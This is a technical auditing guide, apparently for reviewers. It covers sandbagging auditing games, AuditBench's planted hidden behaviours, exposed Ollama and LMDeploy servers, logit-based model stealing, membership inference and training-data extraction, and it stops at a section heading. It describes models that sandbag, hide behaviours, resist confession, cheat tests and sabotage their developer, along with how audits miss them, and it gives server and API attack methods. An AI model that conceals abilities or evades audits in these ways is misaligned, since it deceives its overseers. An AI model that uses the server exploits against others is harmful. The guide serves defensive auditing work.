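In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included such models in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, for example so that a dangerous model appears weak. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tests.

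| Model | What the red team did | Sandbagging? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a much weaker model on many kinds of task | Yes |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on hacking challenges, and to overuse double negatives | Yes |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives | No |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning | No |
| Yew | Added layers that do nothing to a small model, so it looked larger | No |

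A password restored the full abilities of Cedar and Oak, which proved that the models still had them. The blue team did not know the password.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and it classified only Oak correctly. It judged all three innocent models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its certainty.

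The blue team also had probes, which gave better evidence about Cedar than its answers did. The team had trained them on each model's activations while it played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were higher than a trusted reference model's on many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores fell when they entered the password.

The other probe results show why the team did not trust them:

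- Double negatives produced high scores in Baobab and Oak, and the team could not separate this effect from sandbagging.
- Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of harmless conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game.
- Oak's probe did not detect its sandbagging. The team had already rejected this probe, because its score did not rise when they instructed Oak to underperform.

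Before relying on a probe's low score, a reviewer should tell the suspect model to misbehave in the relevant way and see whether the score rises. Every reviewer can make this check, which the rejected probe illustrates.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores improved. This exposed Cedar and reduced the suspicion of Maple, but the team now missed Oak, so it was right about two of the five models. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. But training can also improve honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

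For a client who wants to know what a model can do, restoring its hidden abilities may be more useful than proving that someone hid them. Training on one correct example restored the performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had underperformed. Training on a different task helped Cedar but not Oak, so the reviewer needs examples of the task being tested.

After the game, the researchers also examined Cedar and Oak with a published SAE. Features related to errors, hedging and refusal were more prominent in these two models than in the original model. The original model also had a strong refusal feature on these tests, even though it had not refused anything. A blind team might therefore have made a false accusation.

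### AuditBench and the value of white-box tools

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an automated investigator based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

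The investigator could always chat with the model it was investigating. In each of 13 configurations, it had either one extra tool or none, and it investigated every model 16 times. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous test, since ten different guesses from a reviewer would not help a client much.

| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
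| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the answer, with varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the prompt generator | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools change the format of the conversation by making the suspect model continue a plain text, write the user's side, or complete an answer that the investigator has begun. Another language model supplies many different prompts. The tools do not need access to activations, but they need control over the raw input, which an ordinary API may not allow.

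The white-box tools helped most with the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. Models that had also learned from example conversations were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool beat chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

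The tools could make a large difference on individual behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed particular laws. Chat alone revealed this in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 for an SAE, 14 for an activation oracle and 15 for each of two black-box tools. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so these results may overstate how well all of them work. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but making the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how it had learned the behaviour. In the messages it wrote, the users claimed to work for Anthropic.

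Some failures were due to the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A skilled person or a stronger language model might have followed up the clue, so the benchmark measures the investigator as well as the tool.

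In the UK game, by contrast, probes detected Cedar when black-box methods did not, and making the suspect model write users' messages was of little use. The two studies hid different kinds of behaviour. Many AuditBench models had learned descriptions or examples of a distinctive behaviour, which can leak into other text. Cedar had little to leak because it had learned only to answer as a weaker model would.

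AuditBench did not test comparison with the base model, the method that Petrowitsch and colleagues found very informative. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one automated investigator compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the training much more accurately than one that only used prompts. If a trusted base model is available, a reviewer should start with varied black-box prompts and a comparison with that model. Probes, SAEs and oracles are more useful for following up a particular suspicion.

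### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

Nearly all these results come from models in which researchers planted the behaviour, and real cases may be harder to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues warn that the hidden abilities of models that sandbag because of their own goals may be harder to elicit than those of Cedar and Oak.

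One reply to this objection is to make the test models more varied and their hidden behaviours harder to detect, as AuditBench does. But its results also support the objection. Average success across the tools fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, even though the behaviours were the same. A tool's score therefore depends heavily on how the model was trained to have the behaviour, and nobody knows which kind of training best represents a real case.

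Planted behaviour can also be harder to find than behaviour that develops on its own. Cedar had learned when to underperform and did not need to reason about it, so its written reasoning contained no sign of it. A model that had to work out when to underperform might do so in text that a reviewer could read. Taylor and colleagues also suggest that probes might work better on a model with a clearer representation of its own deception.

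Anthropic reports that one of its automated investigators found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also noticed unusual behaviour in Claude 4, a commercial model without planted behaviour. But nobody had trained Claude 4 to conceal the unusual behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated investigator identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

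The objection is weaker when the suspected attacker is a stranger who fine-tuned a public model, because researchers make their test models the same way. Those test models should also include attempts at concealment, however. The objection is stronger for hidden aims that a developer's own training produced by accident.

A reviewer with enough time can test the tools on a case closer to the one under review. A colleague fine-tunes a copy of the base model to have a harmless hidden habit, and the reviewer examines that copy without knowing what the habit is. The reviewer also runs the tools on a second copy, trained on similar data without the habit, to check for false alarms. If the tools miss the planted habit, the reviewer has little reason to trust a clean result on the suspect model.

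## Finding exposed inference servers and testing who can use them

A model that passes every check on its files, weights and activations may still run on a server that strangers can use or alter. An organisation's list of its model servers is often incomplete, because a developer can start one in minutes without telling anyone. The reviewer first completes the list, then tests what different people can do on each server.

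### Listing the organisation's model servers

Cloud records are the quickest place to start. Bills show which machines have the graphics processors (GPUs) that large models need, and container records show where someone has installed a serving program such as Ollama or vLLM. Firewall rules show which ports (numbered channels on which programs wait for connections) are reachable from the internet.

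Cloud records don't cover office computers, so the reviewer also scans the internal network. Most serving programs have a default port. Cisco, which searched for exposed servers in 2025, lists 11434 for Ollama, 8000 for vLLM, 8000 or 8080 for llama.cpp, 1234 for LM Studio and 4891 for GPT4All. Many ordinary web programs also use port 8000, so the reviewer identifies the program from details in its replies, such as a name in the response headers or a list of models in a recognisable format.

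Headers can mislead. Ollama's own server is written in Go, so a header naming Uvicorn, a Python web server, more likely comes from another program, perhaps a proxy or an imitation. Cisco nevertheless treated the name Uvicorn as a secondary sign of Ollama.

A server can also be public without an open port. Ollama's documentation explains how to publish a server through ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, which relay requests through another company's network. Anyone with the tunnel's address can then reach the model, even if the firewall blocks incoming connections. The reviewer can find these servers by checking machines for tunnel programs and the outgoing connections they make.

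The reviewer then scans the organisation's addresses from outside and looks them up in search engines such as Shodan, Censys and LeakIX, which scan the internet and index what they find. A server that appears in an index but not in the organisation's records is the most urgent result, since probably nobody is updating it. A server missing from these indexes may still be exposed. The search engine may not have scanned it yet, a proxy may have removed the identifying headers, or the server may use an unusual port.

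One scan is not enough to find every exposed server. *Silent Brothers*, a study of public Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys, found that 36% of the hosts appeared only once in 293 days of scanning. Before testing any address, the reviewer should confirm that it still belongs to the organisation, because cloud providers reassign old addresses to other customers.

### How an Ollama server becomes public

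By default, Ollama binds to 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 makes it accept connections on every network the machine is attached to. People often do this to use the model from another computer. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone on the internet can connect.

The security company Cyera states that Ollama listens on all networks by default, which contradicts Ollama's documentation. Cyera may be describing the Docker image, a packaged version that many servers use. Wiz's *Probllama* reports that an ordinary Linux installation listens only on the local machine, but the Docker image exposes the API server publicly. The reviewer should therefore check which address Ollama listens on for each machine and not assume the documented default. LMDeploy, another serving program, listens on all networks and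 leaves API keys off by default, according to GitHub's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026).

Ollama's local API has no built-in authentication. Ollama's *Authentication* describes a setting, `OLLAMA_API_KEY`, that holds a key for the company's cloud service. The setting does not protect the local server, though a reviewer who sees it in a configuration file could easily assume it does.

LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* traces requests for built-in authentication to October 2023. The maintainers turned down working code for it in 2024 and recommended a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives requests first and forwards the permitted ones. They argue that organisations authenticate users in different ways and that Ollama should concentrate on serving models. LeakIX replies that most users never set up the proxy, and compares Ollama to the database MongoDB, which changed its open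 defaults after attackers wiped over 27,000 databases in January 2017. The number of open servers supports LeakIX's view of user behaviour, although a well-configured proxy does work.

A proxy does not necessarily require users to log in. Ollama's documentation, for example, includes a sample configuration for the Nginx proxy that forwards every request without asking for a password.

### Answering prompts and managing models

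The reviewer next lists each server's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts different kinds of request. Some servers publish a machine-readable list at `/openapi.json`. For others, the reviewer can use the documentation, such as Ollama's *API* reference.

A stranger who can use an endpoint that answers prompts gets free computing time. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use open servers to write spam, phishing messages and disinformation while the owner pays for the electricity. The answers may also reveal information, even when the caller is authorized to use the endpoint.

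Other endpoints list, download, create, copy or delete models. Abuse of these is usually more serious because its effects last and reach every later user. A stranger could delete a model, fill the disk with downloads, or create a model with a hostile system prompt. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a post on the blog insecurestack, reports a test on the author's own machine that confirmed Ollama deletes a model without asking for credentials. If someone replaces an approved model with another of the same name, the earlier checks on files and weights no longer apply to the model users receive. LeakIX adds that the endpoint for publishing models can send a company's privately fine-tuned weights to somebody else.

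Ordinary users rarely need to manage models, so an organisation can usually restrict these endpoints to administrators without inconveniencing anyone.

### Testing with three identities

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A server can authenticate callers correctly but still fail at authorisation, for example by requiring a key but letting every key holder delete models. The reviewer therefore sends each request three times: with no credentials, with an ordinary user's and with an administrator's. The administrator's request is a control. If it also fails, the request may be malformed, so the other two refusals are not evidence that the server restricts access.

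The status code a server returns is the first sign of who can use it. Code 200 means success, 401 means that valid credentials are missing, and 403 means that the server refuses the request. Cisco tested servers by asking a simple question with a known answer. A 200 code with the right answer showed that the server ran prompts for anyone.

Every Ollama endpoint in the table should return 401 or 403 to a caller with no credentials, or the connection should fail. Ollama does not check credentials itself, so the proxy has to refuse these callers. The error codes in the last column follow API Evangelist, a catalogue of APIs.

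| Endpoint | What it does | Expected response to an ordinary user | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `POST /api/generate`, `POST /api/chat` | Answers a prompt | 200 and an answer | An answer without credentials |
| `GET /api/tags`, `GET /api/ps` | Lists installed models, or those in memory | 200 if users choose their own model, otherwise 403 | A list without credentials |
| `POST /api/show` | Gives details of a model | 403, unless users need the details | Details without credentials |
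| `POST /api/pull` | Downloads a model | 403 | 200, or 400 for an incomplete request |
| `POST /api/create` | Creates a model | 403 | 200, or 400 for an incomplete request |
| `POST /api/copy` | Copies a model | 403 | 200, or 404 for a model that does not exist |
| `DELETE /api/delete` | Deletes a model | 403 | 200, or 404 for a model that does not exist |
| `POST /api/push` | Sends a model to a registry | 403 | 200, or 400 for an incomplete request |

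The last five rows include error codes because the reviewer should test access without deleting or replacing a working model. Asking the server to delete a model with an invented name is harmless. If access control works, the proxy refuses the request before it reaches Ollama. A 404 from Ollama means it accepted the request and looked for the model, so it would probably have deleted a real one. Some proxies also return 404 for blocked addresses, but the reviewer can check Ollama's output or the error text to see which program replied. A 401 from the push endpoint is also ambiguous, because it may come from the remote registry. If a test has to change something, the reviewer should run it on a copy of the server.

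Reviewers can easily miss two gaps in a proxy's protection. Ollama also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, at addresses that begin with `/v1`, so a proxy rule that covers only `/api` leaves those addresses unprotected. Cisco found OpenAI-style addresses on 88.89% of the endpoints it discovered, so an attacker needs only one tool for many kinds of server. A proxy also gives no protection if people can connect directly to port 11434, so the reviewer repeats the tests against that port from outside the network and from an ordinary office computer.

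### Limits on use

A caller with valid credentials can still use up the server's capacity or the budget. By default, Ollama processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more before it returns 503, the code for an overloaded server. This limit protects the server but doesn't divide its capacity fairly, since a single caller can fill the queue.

The organisation therefore needs a limit for each user, normally in the proxy. To test it, the reviewer asks for an account with a very low limit and sends slightly more requests than it allows. The server should reject the excess requests with status 429 (too many requests), while a second account continues to work. To control spending, the limit must also count tokens or money, because one long prompt with a long answer can cost more than hundreds of short ones. The reviewer can test this in the same way.

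### Logs, tools and stored keys

According to LeakIX, Ollama does not log requests by default, so the proxy has to log them. The reviewer can send a few requests at recorded times, including some that the proxy should refuse, and ask the operator to find them in the log. A useful log entry gives the time, account, caller's address, endpoint and result. If the operator can't find the refused requests, they would also miss a stranger trying one endpoint after another.

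Alerts need a similar test. Elastic's detection rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* runs every five minutes and raises an alert when Ollama accepts a connection from an outside address. It suits a server that should have no outside callers. If a proxy on the same machine forwards requests to Ollama, Ollama receives only local connections, so the rule would probably not detect a stranger who came through the proxy.

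Tools increase the damage that an open server can do. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calling, meaning that their models could request the use of a tool. In Ollama's API, the model writes the request, and a separate program decides whether to run it. The scan could not show how many hosts were connected to working tools, so SentinelLABS overstated its findings when it described these hosts as able to execute code and reach other systems.

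Within their own organization's systems, the reviewer can inspect that separate program, list its tools and check whose permissions they use. A tool that searches company documents with an administrator's rights may let every user read all of them. To test this, the reviewer puts a harmless document containing a unique phrase where only administrators may read it, then asks about the phrase from an ordinary account. If the answer reveals the document's contents, the tool is giving that account access it shouldn't have.

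The server may also hold keys to other services. After an operator signs in to Ollama's cloud service, the local server automatically authenticates requests for cloud models, including those that arrive through its API. Someone who reaches that API could therefore run cloud models on the operator's account without seeing the key. The reviewer should list every key and cloud permission the server holds and ask the operator to remove the unnecessary ones.

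### Why counts of exposed servers differ

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to about 300,000. *Vulnerable Ollama instances*, a post that relied on Shodan, gives one of the highest counts.

| Source | Date | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | Shodan, using the default port and the name Ollama | 1,139 |
| *Vulnerable Ollama instances* | July 2025 | Shodan's product filter for Ollama | About 271,000 |
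| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Its own scans, counting servers without authentication | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan's product filter for Ollama | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not given | About 300,000 |

Much of the variation in these counts comes from the length of time each one covers. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared in nearly ten months, including about 63,000 that appeared only once. Many were on home or telecom networks, where an address can change, so one computer may have been counted as several hosts. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

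Those observations average about 24,700 a day, so the scans found at most that many different hosts on a typical day. Xu and colleagues counted 16,059 on one day in February 2026. Together with LeakIX's figure, these numbers suggest that scanners could see between 12,000 and 25,000 servers at any one time in that period. The larger totals may cover a longer period or include other things.

Counts also depend on the search method. Shodan's product filter gave about 271,000 results in July 2025 and just over 25,000 in April 2026. Nine in ten servers are unlikely to have disappeared, so Shodan probably changed how it recognises Ollama or how long it keeps old results. Insecurestack's comparison with Cisco is poor evidence of a 22-fold increase because the two searches may have differed. The blog describes them as the same, but Cisco's published example also specifies the default port.

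Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers run to record attacks. A good honeypot looks like a real server, so a scan is likely to count it as one. Cisco, LeakIX and SentinelLABS do not report removing honeypots from their counts, and the share of honeypots is unknown.

### Reachable and usable servers

Only 214 (18.8%) of the 1,139 servers that Cisco found had a live model. The others accepted connections but had no model running. insecurestack sampled 254 hosts in the European Union and found a model in memory on 8–12% of them, depending on the time of day.

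The second figure is closer to a measure of recent use. Ollama removes a model from memory after five idle minutes by default and reloads it when the next request arrives, so an idle server may still answer a stranger's prompts. A server with no installed models is not safe either, because a stranger may be able to download one to it. An organisation should therefore record separately whether each of its servers accepts connections, answers prompts and allows changes to its models.

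### The Ollama memory leak

A flaw made public in May 2026 shows why access to the management endpoints can matter. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 used the size that a GGUF file declared for its weights without checking it. If the file held less data than declared, Ollama read past the end of the data while converting the model to another number format. It then saved whatever came next in memory as part of the new model.

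That memory could contain API keys, system prompts and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. An attacker could trigger the flaw through the endpoint that creates models, then use the push endpoint to send the result to their own server. Neither endpoint required credentials. The organisation that registered the flaw scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10, and Cyera, which discovered it, scored it at 9.1. Cyera demonstrated the leak on a test server but reported no real attacks.

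A proxy that blocked outsiders from creating or publishing models would have stopped this attack even on an old version. Upgrading fixes the flaw but does not protect keys that have already leaked, so an organisation whose server was open should also replace every key the server held.

### The LMDeploy flaw and the 13-hour attack

Blocking the management endpoints would not have prevented the main attack on LMDeploy, which serves models that accept images. Users can give the server a web address from which to fetch an image. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail*, versions before 0.12.3 did not check whether that address was inside the organisation's own network. An outsider could therefore make the server contact machines they could not reach directly, a weakness known as server-side request forgery. One possible target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a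 cloud machine can obtain temporary credentials.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot running vulnerable software. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The attacker tried the metadata service, looked for databases on the same machine, requested the list of endpoints and tried an administrative endpoint that disconnects parts of a distributed server. That endpoint had no authentication by default.

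Sysdig recorded the first attempt 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The maintainers had published it on the project's own page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attempt, but Sysdig did not count from that date because project pages are hard to search. The honeypot only went up after the later publication, so it could not have recorded an earlier attempt, and there may have been earlier ones elsewhere. The record also does not show that anyone broke into a real company's server within 13 hours of the later publication.

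It is still a good reason not to wait for a monthly update. To help protect against similar flaws, Sysdig also recommends allowing only the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, which requires a token that a simple image request cannot obtain, and limiting outgoing connections to the few services the model server needs.

### What a version check finds and misses

Ollama reports its version at `/api/version`, according to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. The reviewer compares this number with published advisories. This check is quick, changes nothing on the server and can reveal serious unpatched flaws. About 1,000 of LeakIX's 12,269 servers still ran versions with a 2024 flaw that let a stranger take control of the server. But a version number doesn't show whether the server has an authenticating proxy, so the other 92% would have passed a check for that flaw while remaining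 open to anyone.

A version check can also find flaws that a network scan misses. NCC Group's *Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack* describes how, in Ollama versions before 0.1.29, a malicious website could reach the server through the browser of someone on the same machine. The attack worked even if the server accepted only local connections, so a scan from outside would not have revealed the flaw.

The check depends on the advisories being complete. Ollama's maintainers shared a fix for the memory leak on 25 February 2026, but the flaw had no public CVE number, the identifier most automated checks use, until 1 May. A tool that relied on CVE numbers could not have flagged it during those 65 days.

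An official fix can also be incomplete, as happened with LMDeploy. Version 0.12.3 refuses image addresses inside the private network, but according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass*, versions up to 0.14.0 check only the first address, so an outside site can redirect the server to a private one. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* reported that the developers had fixed this flaw in the source code but had not yet included the fix in a numbered release. At that point, the newest release was vulnerable, and a server built from the fixed code might have looked outdated.

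The reviewer should record the exact build and any separate patches, then test that important protections work. For LMDeploy, the reviewer can set up a harmless internal web page on a test network and check that the server refuses to fetch it, both directly and through a redirect.

### Other people's servers

These tests are only for servers within the agreed scope, and a missing password does not give a reviewer permission to test a server. Sending even one harmless question to an open server may be illegal, depending on the country and the circumstances, so a reviewer who wants to do so should take legal advice first.

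Researchers differ in how much they test on servers they don't own. Cisco used Shodan's index to avoid scanning the internet itself, then sent a test prompt to the servers it found. insecurestack read lists of models from other people's servers but tested deletion only on the author's own. Looking up an address in an index doesn't contact the server, but reading its list of models does, and sending a prompt also uses the owner's computing time. Deleting or adding a model on someone else's server could cause real damage, which curiosity about security doesn't justify.

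Publishing results can also harm the owners. Cisco found that some custom model names identified the organisation behind the server, so it withheld them. LeakIX makes its results searchable but lets owners request removal.

If a reviewer finds a stranger's open server, the safest course is to stop testing and tell the owner or the hosting company, giving the address, the time and what was visible. The right person to contact may be hard to identify. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 19% of the hosts it studied, and insecurestack notes that an outsider cannot tell a student's project from a service that handles customer data.

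## Measuring what an API's answers give away

A server can check every caller's credentials and still reveal secrets in its answers. An ordinary customer may be able to work out the model's dimensions, recover training text, read the operator's hidden instructions (the system prompt) or learn what another customer asked. The reviewer tests for these leaks from an ordinary account, using only requests that the service permits. The operator already knows the hidden dimension, the system prompt and the training records, so it can check recovered secrets against the real values, which an attacker can't do.

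Published figures for defences are a weak substitute for such a test. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks.

### How logits reveal the hidden dimension

A language model's last layer multiplies its final activations by a matrix to produce the logits:

z = W × a

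Here a is the list of activations, and its length is the hidden dimension. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z holds one logit for each token. In LLaMA 7B, a has 4,096 numbers and z has 32,000. Because the model computes all the logits from a, they can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways.

The table shows an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, a = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, a = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, a = (5, 5) |
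|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can notice that the third column is twice the first plus the second. A fourth prompt would also give some combination of the first two columns. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Each column here has four entries, but the rank is 2, which is the hidden dimension.

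In a real model, rounding means that no column is an exact combination of others, so the tester calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much it varies in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They found the drop at 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension is 768, they found it at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

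Commercial APIs return log-probabilities, not logits:

log-probability of token i = zᵢ − log(Σ exp(zⱼ))

The subtracted term is the same for every token in one answer, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A table of these differences reveals the hidden dimension in the same way.

At the time, OpenAI's API returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this setting to raise different tokens into the top five, so they could read the scores of the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. Recovering the dimension cost $1 for the small model ada and $200 to $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.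 For ada and another small model, babbage, they also recovered the matrix W, up to an unknown change of coordinates, for less than $20.

### What changed after 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block this attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues list possible defences, including removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together. The last only slows an attacker, because the attack still works without log-probabilities at about ten times the cost.

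Adding random noise to the logits may not conceal a model's hidden dimension. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to the logits of a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64. The estimated rank was still 64 when the noise was as large as the logits, although the recovered matrix became less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits to disrupt the rank calculation. An operator that adopts such a defence should check that it changes the rank estimate for the operator's own model.

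Nobody has extended the attack to recover a whole commercial model. Khilar's explanation is that very different lower layers can produce identical answers. In another toy model, 87.5% of the weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. This does not prove that large models have the same limit, but Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer.

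To test a service, the reviewer requests log-probabilities and logit bias, separately and together, on every endpoint that generates text. If the service provides enough scores, the reviewer collects them for more prompts and more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, then looks for the drop in singular values. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, this takes at least 4,096 × 4,096 scores, or about 4.2 million requests if each returns four new scores. The report should give the number of requests needed to estimate the hidden dimension correctly, and their cost, so that the operator can compare these figures with its rate limits.

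The leak does not matter for an open model, because its dimensions are already public. The operator of a private model can turn off log-probabilities, but customers then lose a useful way to check which model they are getting.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation trains one model on the answers of another. It doesn't recover the original weights, but it needs only text, so hiding log-probabilities does not prevent it. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The risk is that a customer distils somebody else's model in violation of the terms of service.

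According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check the account records behind its claim. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, treats the claim as an allegation.

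The claimed figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. An operator therefore needs to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or prompts that together cover a subject systematically. To test this monitoring, the reviewer can divide a large set of prompts among several test accounts and count how many answers the accounts receive before the operator links them.

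Counting an API's answers does not measure how much ability someone could copy from them. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which models trained on another model's answers mostly learned its style and seldom its factual knowledge or skills. An operator can measure how much ability transfers by fine-tuning a small model on a sample of answers, then testing it on tasks outside the sample. Limits and monitoring can make distillation harder, but no setting can remove the risk entirely because the answers are what customers pay for.

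### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital fine-tuned a model only on cancer patients' notes, learning that someone's notes were included reveals their diagnosis.

Training usually makes a model assign higher probabilities to the text it was trained on. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so many attacks compare the suspect with a reference model:

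score(x) = log-probability of x under the suspect − log-probability of x under the reference

A proverb will probably get a high log-probability from both models, and therefore an ordinary score. An unusual medical note gets a high score if only the suspect model assigns it a high log-probability.

AUC is a poor summary of a membership inference attack because it averages over all records. Suppose an attack identifies 20 of 1,000 patients with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is only about 0.51, but it has exposed 20 people. Researchers therefore also report recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, which shows how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging few non-members.

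*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its attack, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method. The attack found 19.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% on one dataset, and 2.6% at a rate of 0.1% on another. At the 1% rate, about 95% of the records it flagged would be members if half the candidates were, but only about 17% would be if one in 100 candidates were.

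Attacks on pre-training data are weaker. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tested a powerful attack on models with up to a billion weights. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. These models are small by current standards, so the result is only indirect evidence about the largest ones. Zhou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attacks on pre-training data did barely better than guessing. It attributed many apparent successes to other differences between members and non-members. For instance, if all the non-members were newer, an attack could succeed by recognising dates.

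An operator can avoid that mistake by setting aside a random sample of records before fine-tuning. The reviewer scores both the training records and the unused records through the API, sets the threshold so that 1% of the unused records exceed it, and reports the share of training records above it. Measuring at 0.1% requires several thousand unused records, because with 1,000 the threshold depends on a single record.

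The most direct defence is to withhold log-probabilities for the text a user submits. OpenAI's API once returned them, but the company removed the option. Operators can also delete duplicate records before training or use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Fine-tuning data needs the most protection because, according to Zhou and colleagues, the datasets are small and heavily duplicated.

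### Recovering training text

In an extraction attack, the model outputs the training text itself. Zhou and colleagues report that memorisation increases with model size and with how often a passage appears in the training data. They also describe an attack that made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the rate in normal use.

Open-weight models can memorise very long passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that a single opening passage can be enough to rebuild a highly memorised book. On some books, Llama 3 and later models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate. An average over many books would not reveal these cases.

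*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on 14 books. Most of the outputs the researchers inspected by eye matched at least part of the first chapter almost word for word, then often diverged from the book. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text-continuation stage usually cost less than $1. The study shows that extraction from commercial services is possible, but 14 books are too few to estimate how often it works. The researchers do not rank the models by resistance.

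An operator who has the training data can give the model the beginnings of randomly chosen passages from it and count how often the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. The reviewer should run the same test on similar passages that were not in the training data, because a model may correctly continue a standard legal notice without having memorised that copy. A separate sample should cover passages that contain names or passwords, or that appear many times in the training data, since leaks of these are more likely or more harmful.

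Removing secrets and duplicates before training is the best defence. A filter can also block answers that match the training data, but if it blocks a passage only for that reason, the refusal confirms that the passage was in the data. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that filtering answers, and even removing duplicates, can undermine privacy guarantees that hold for the model alone.

### Disclosure of system prompts

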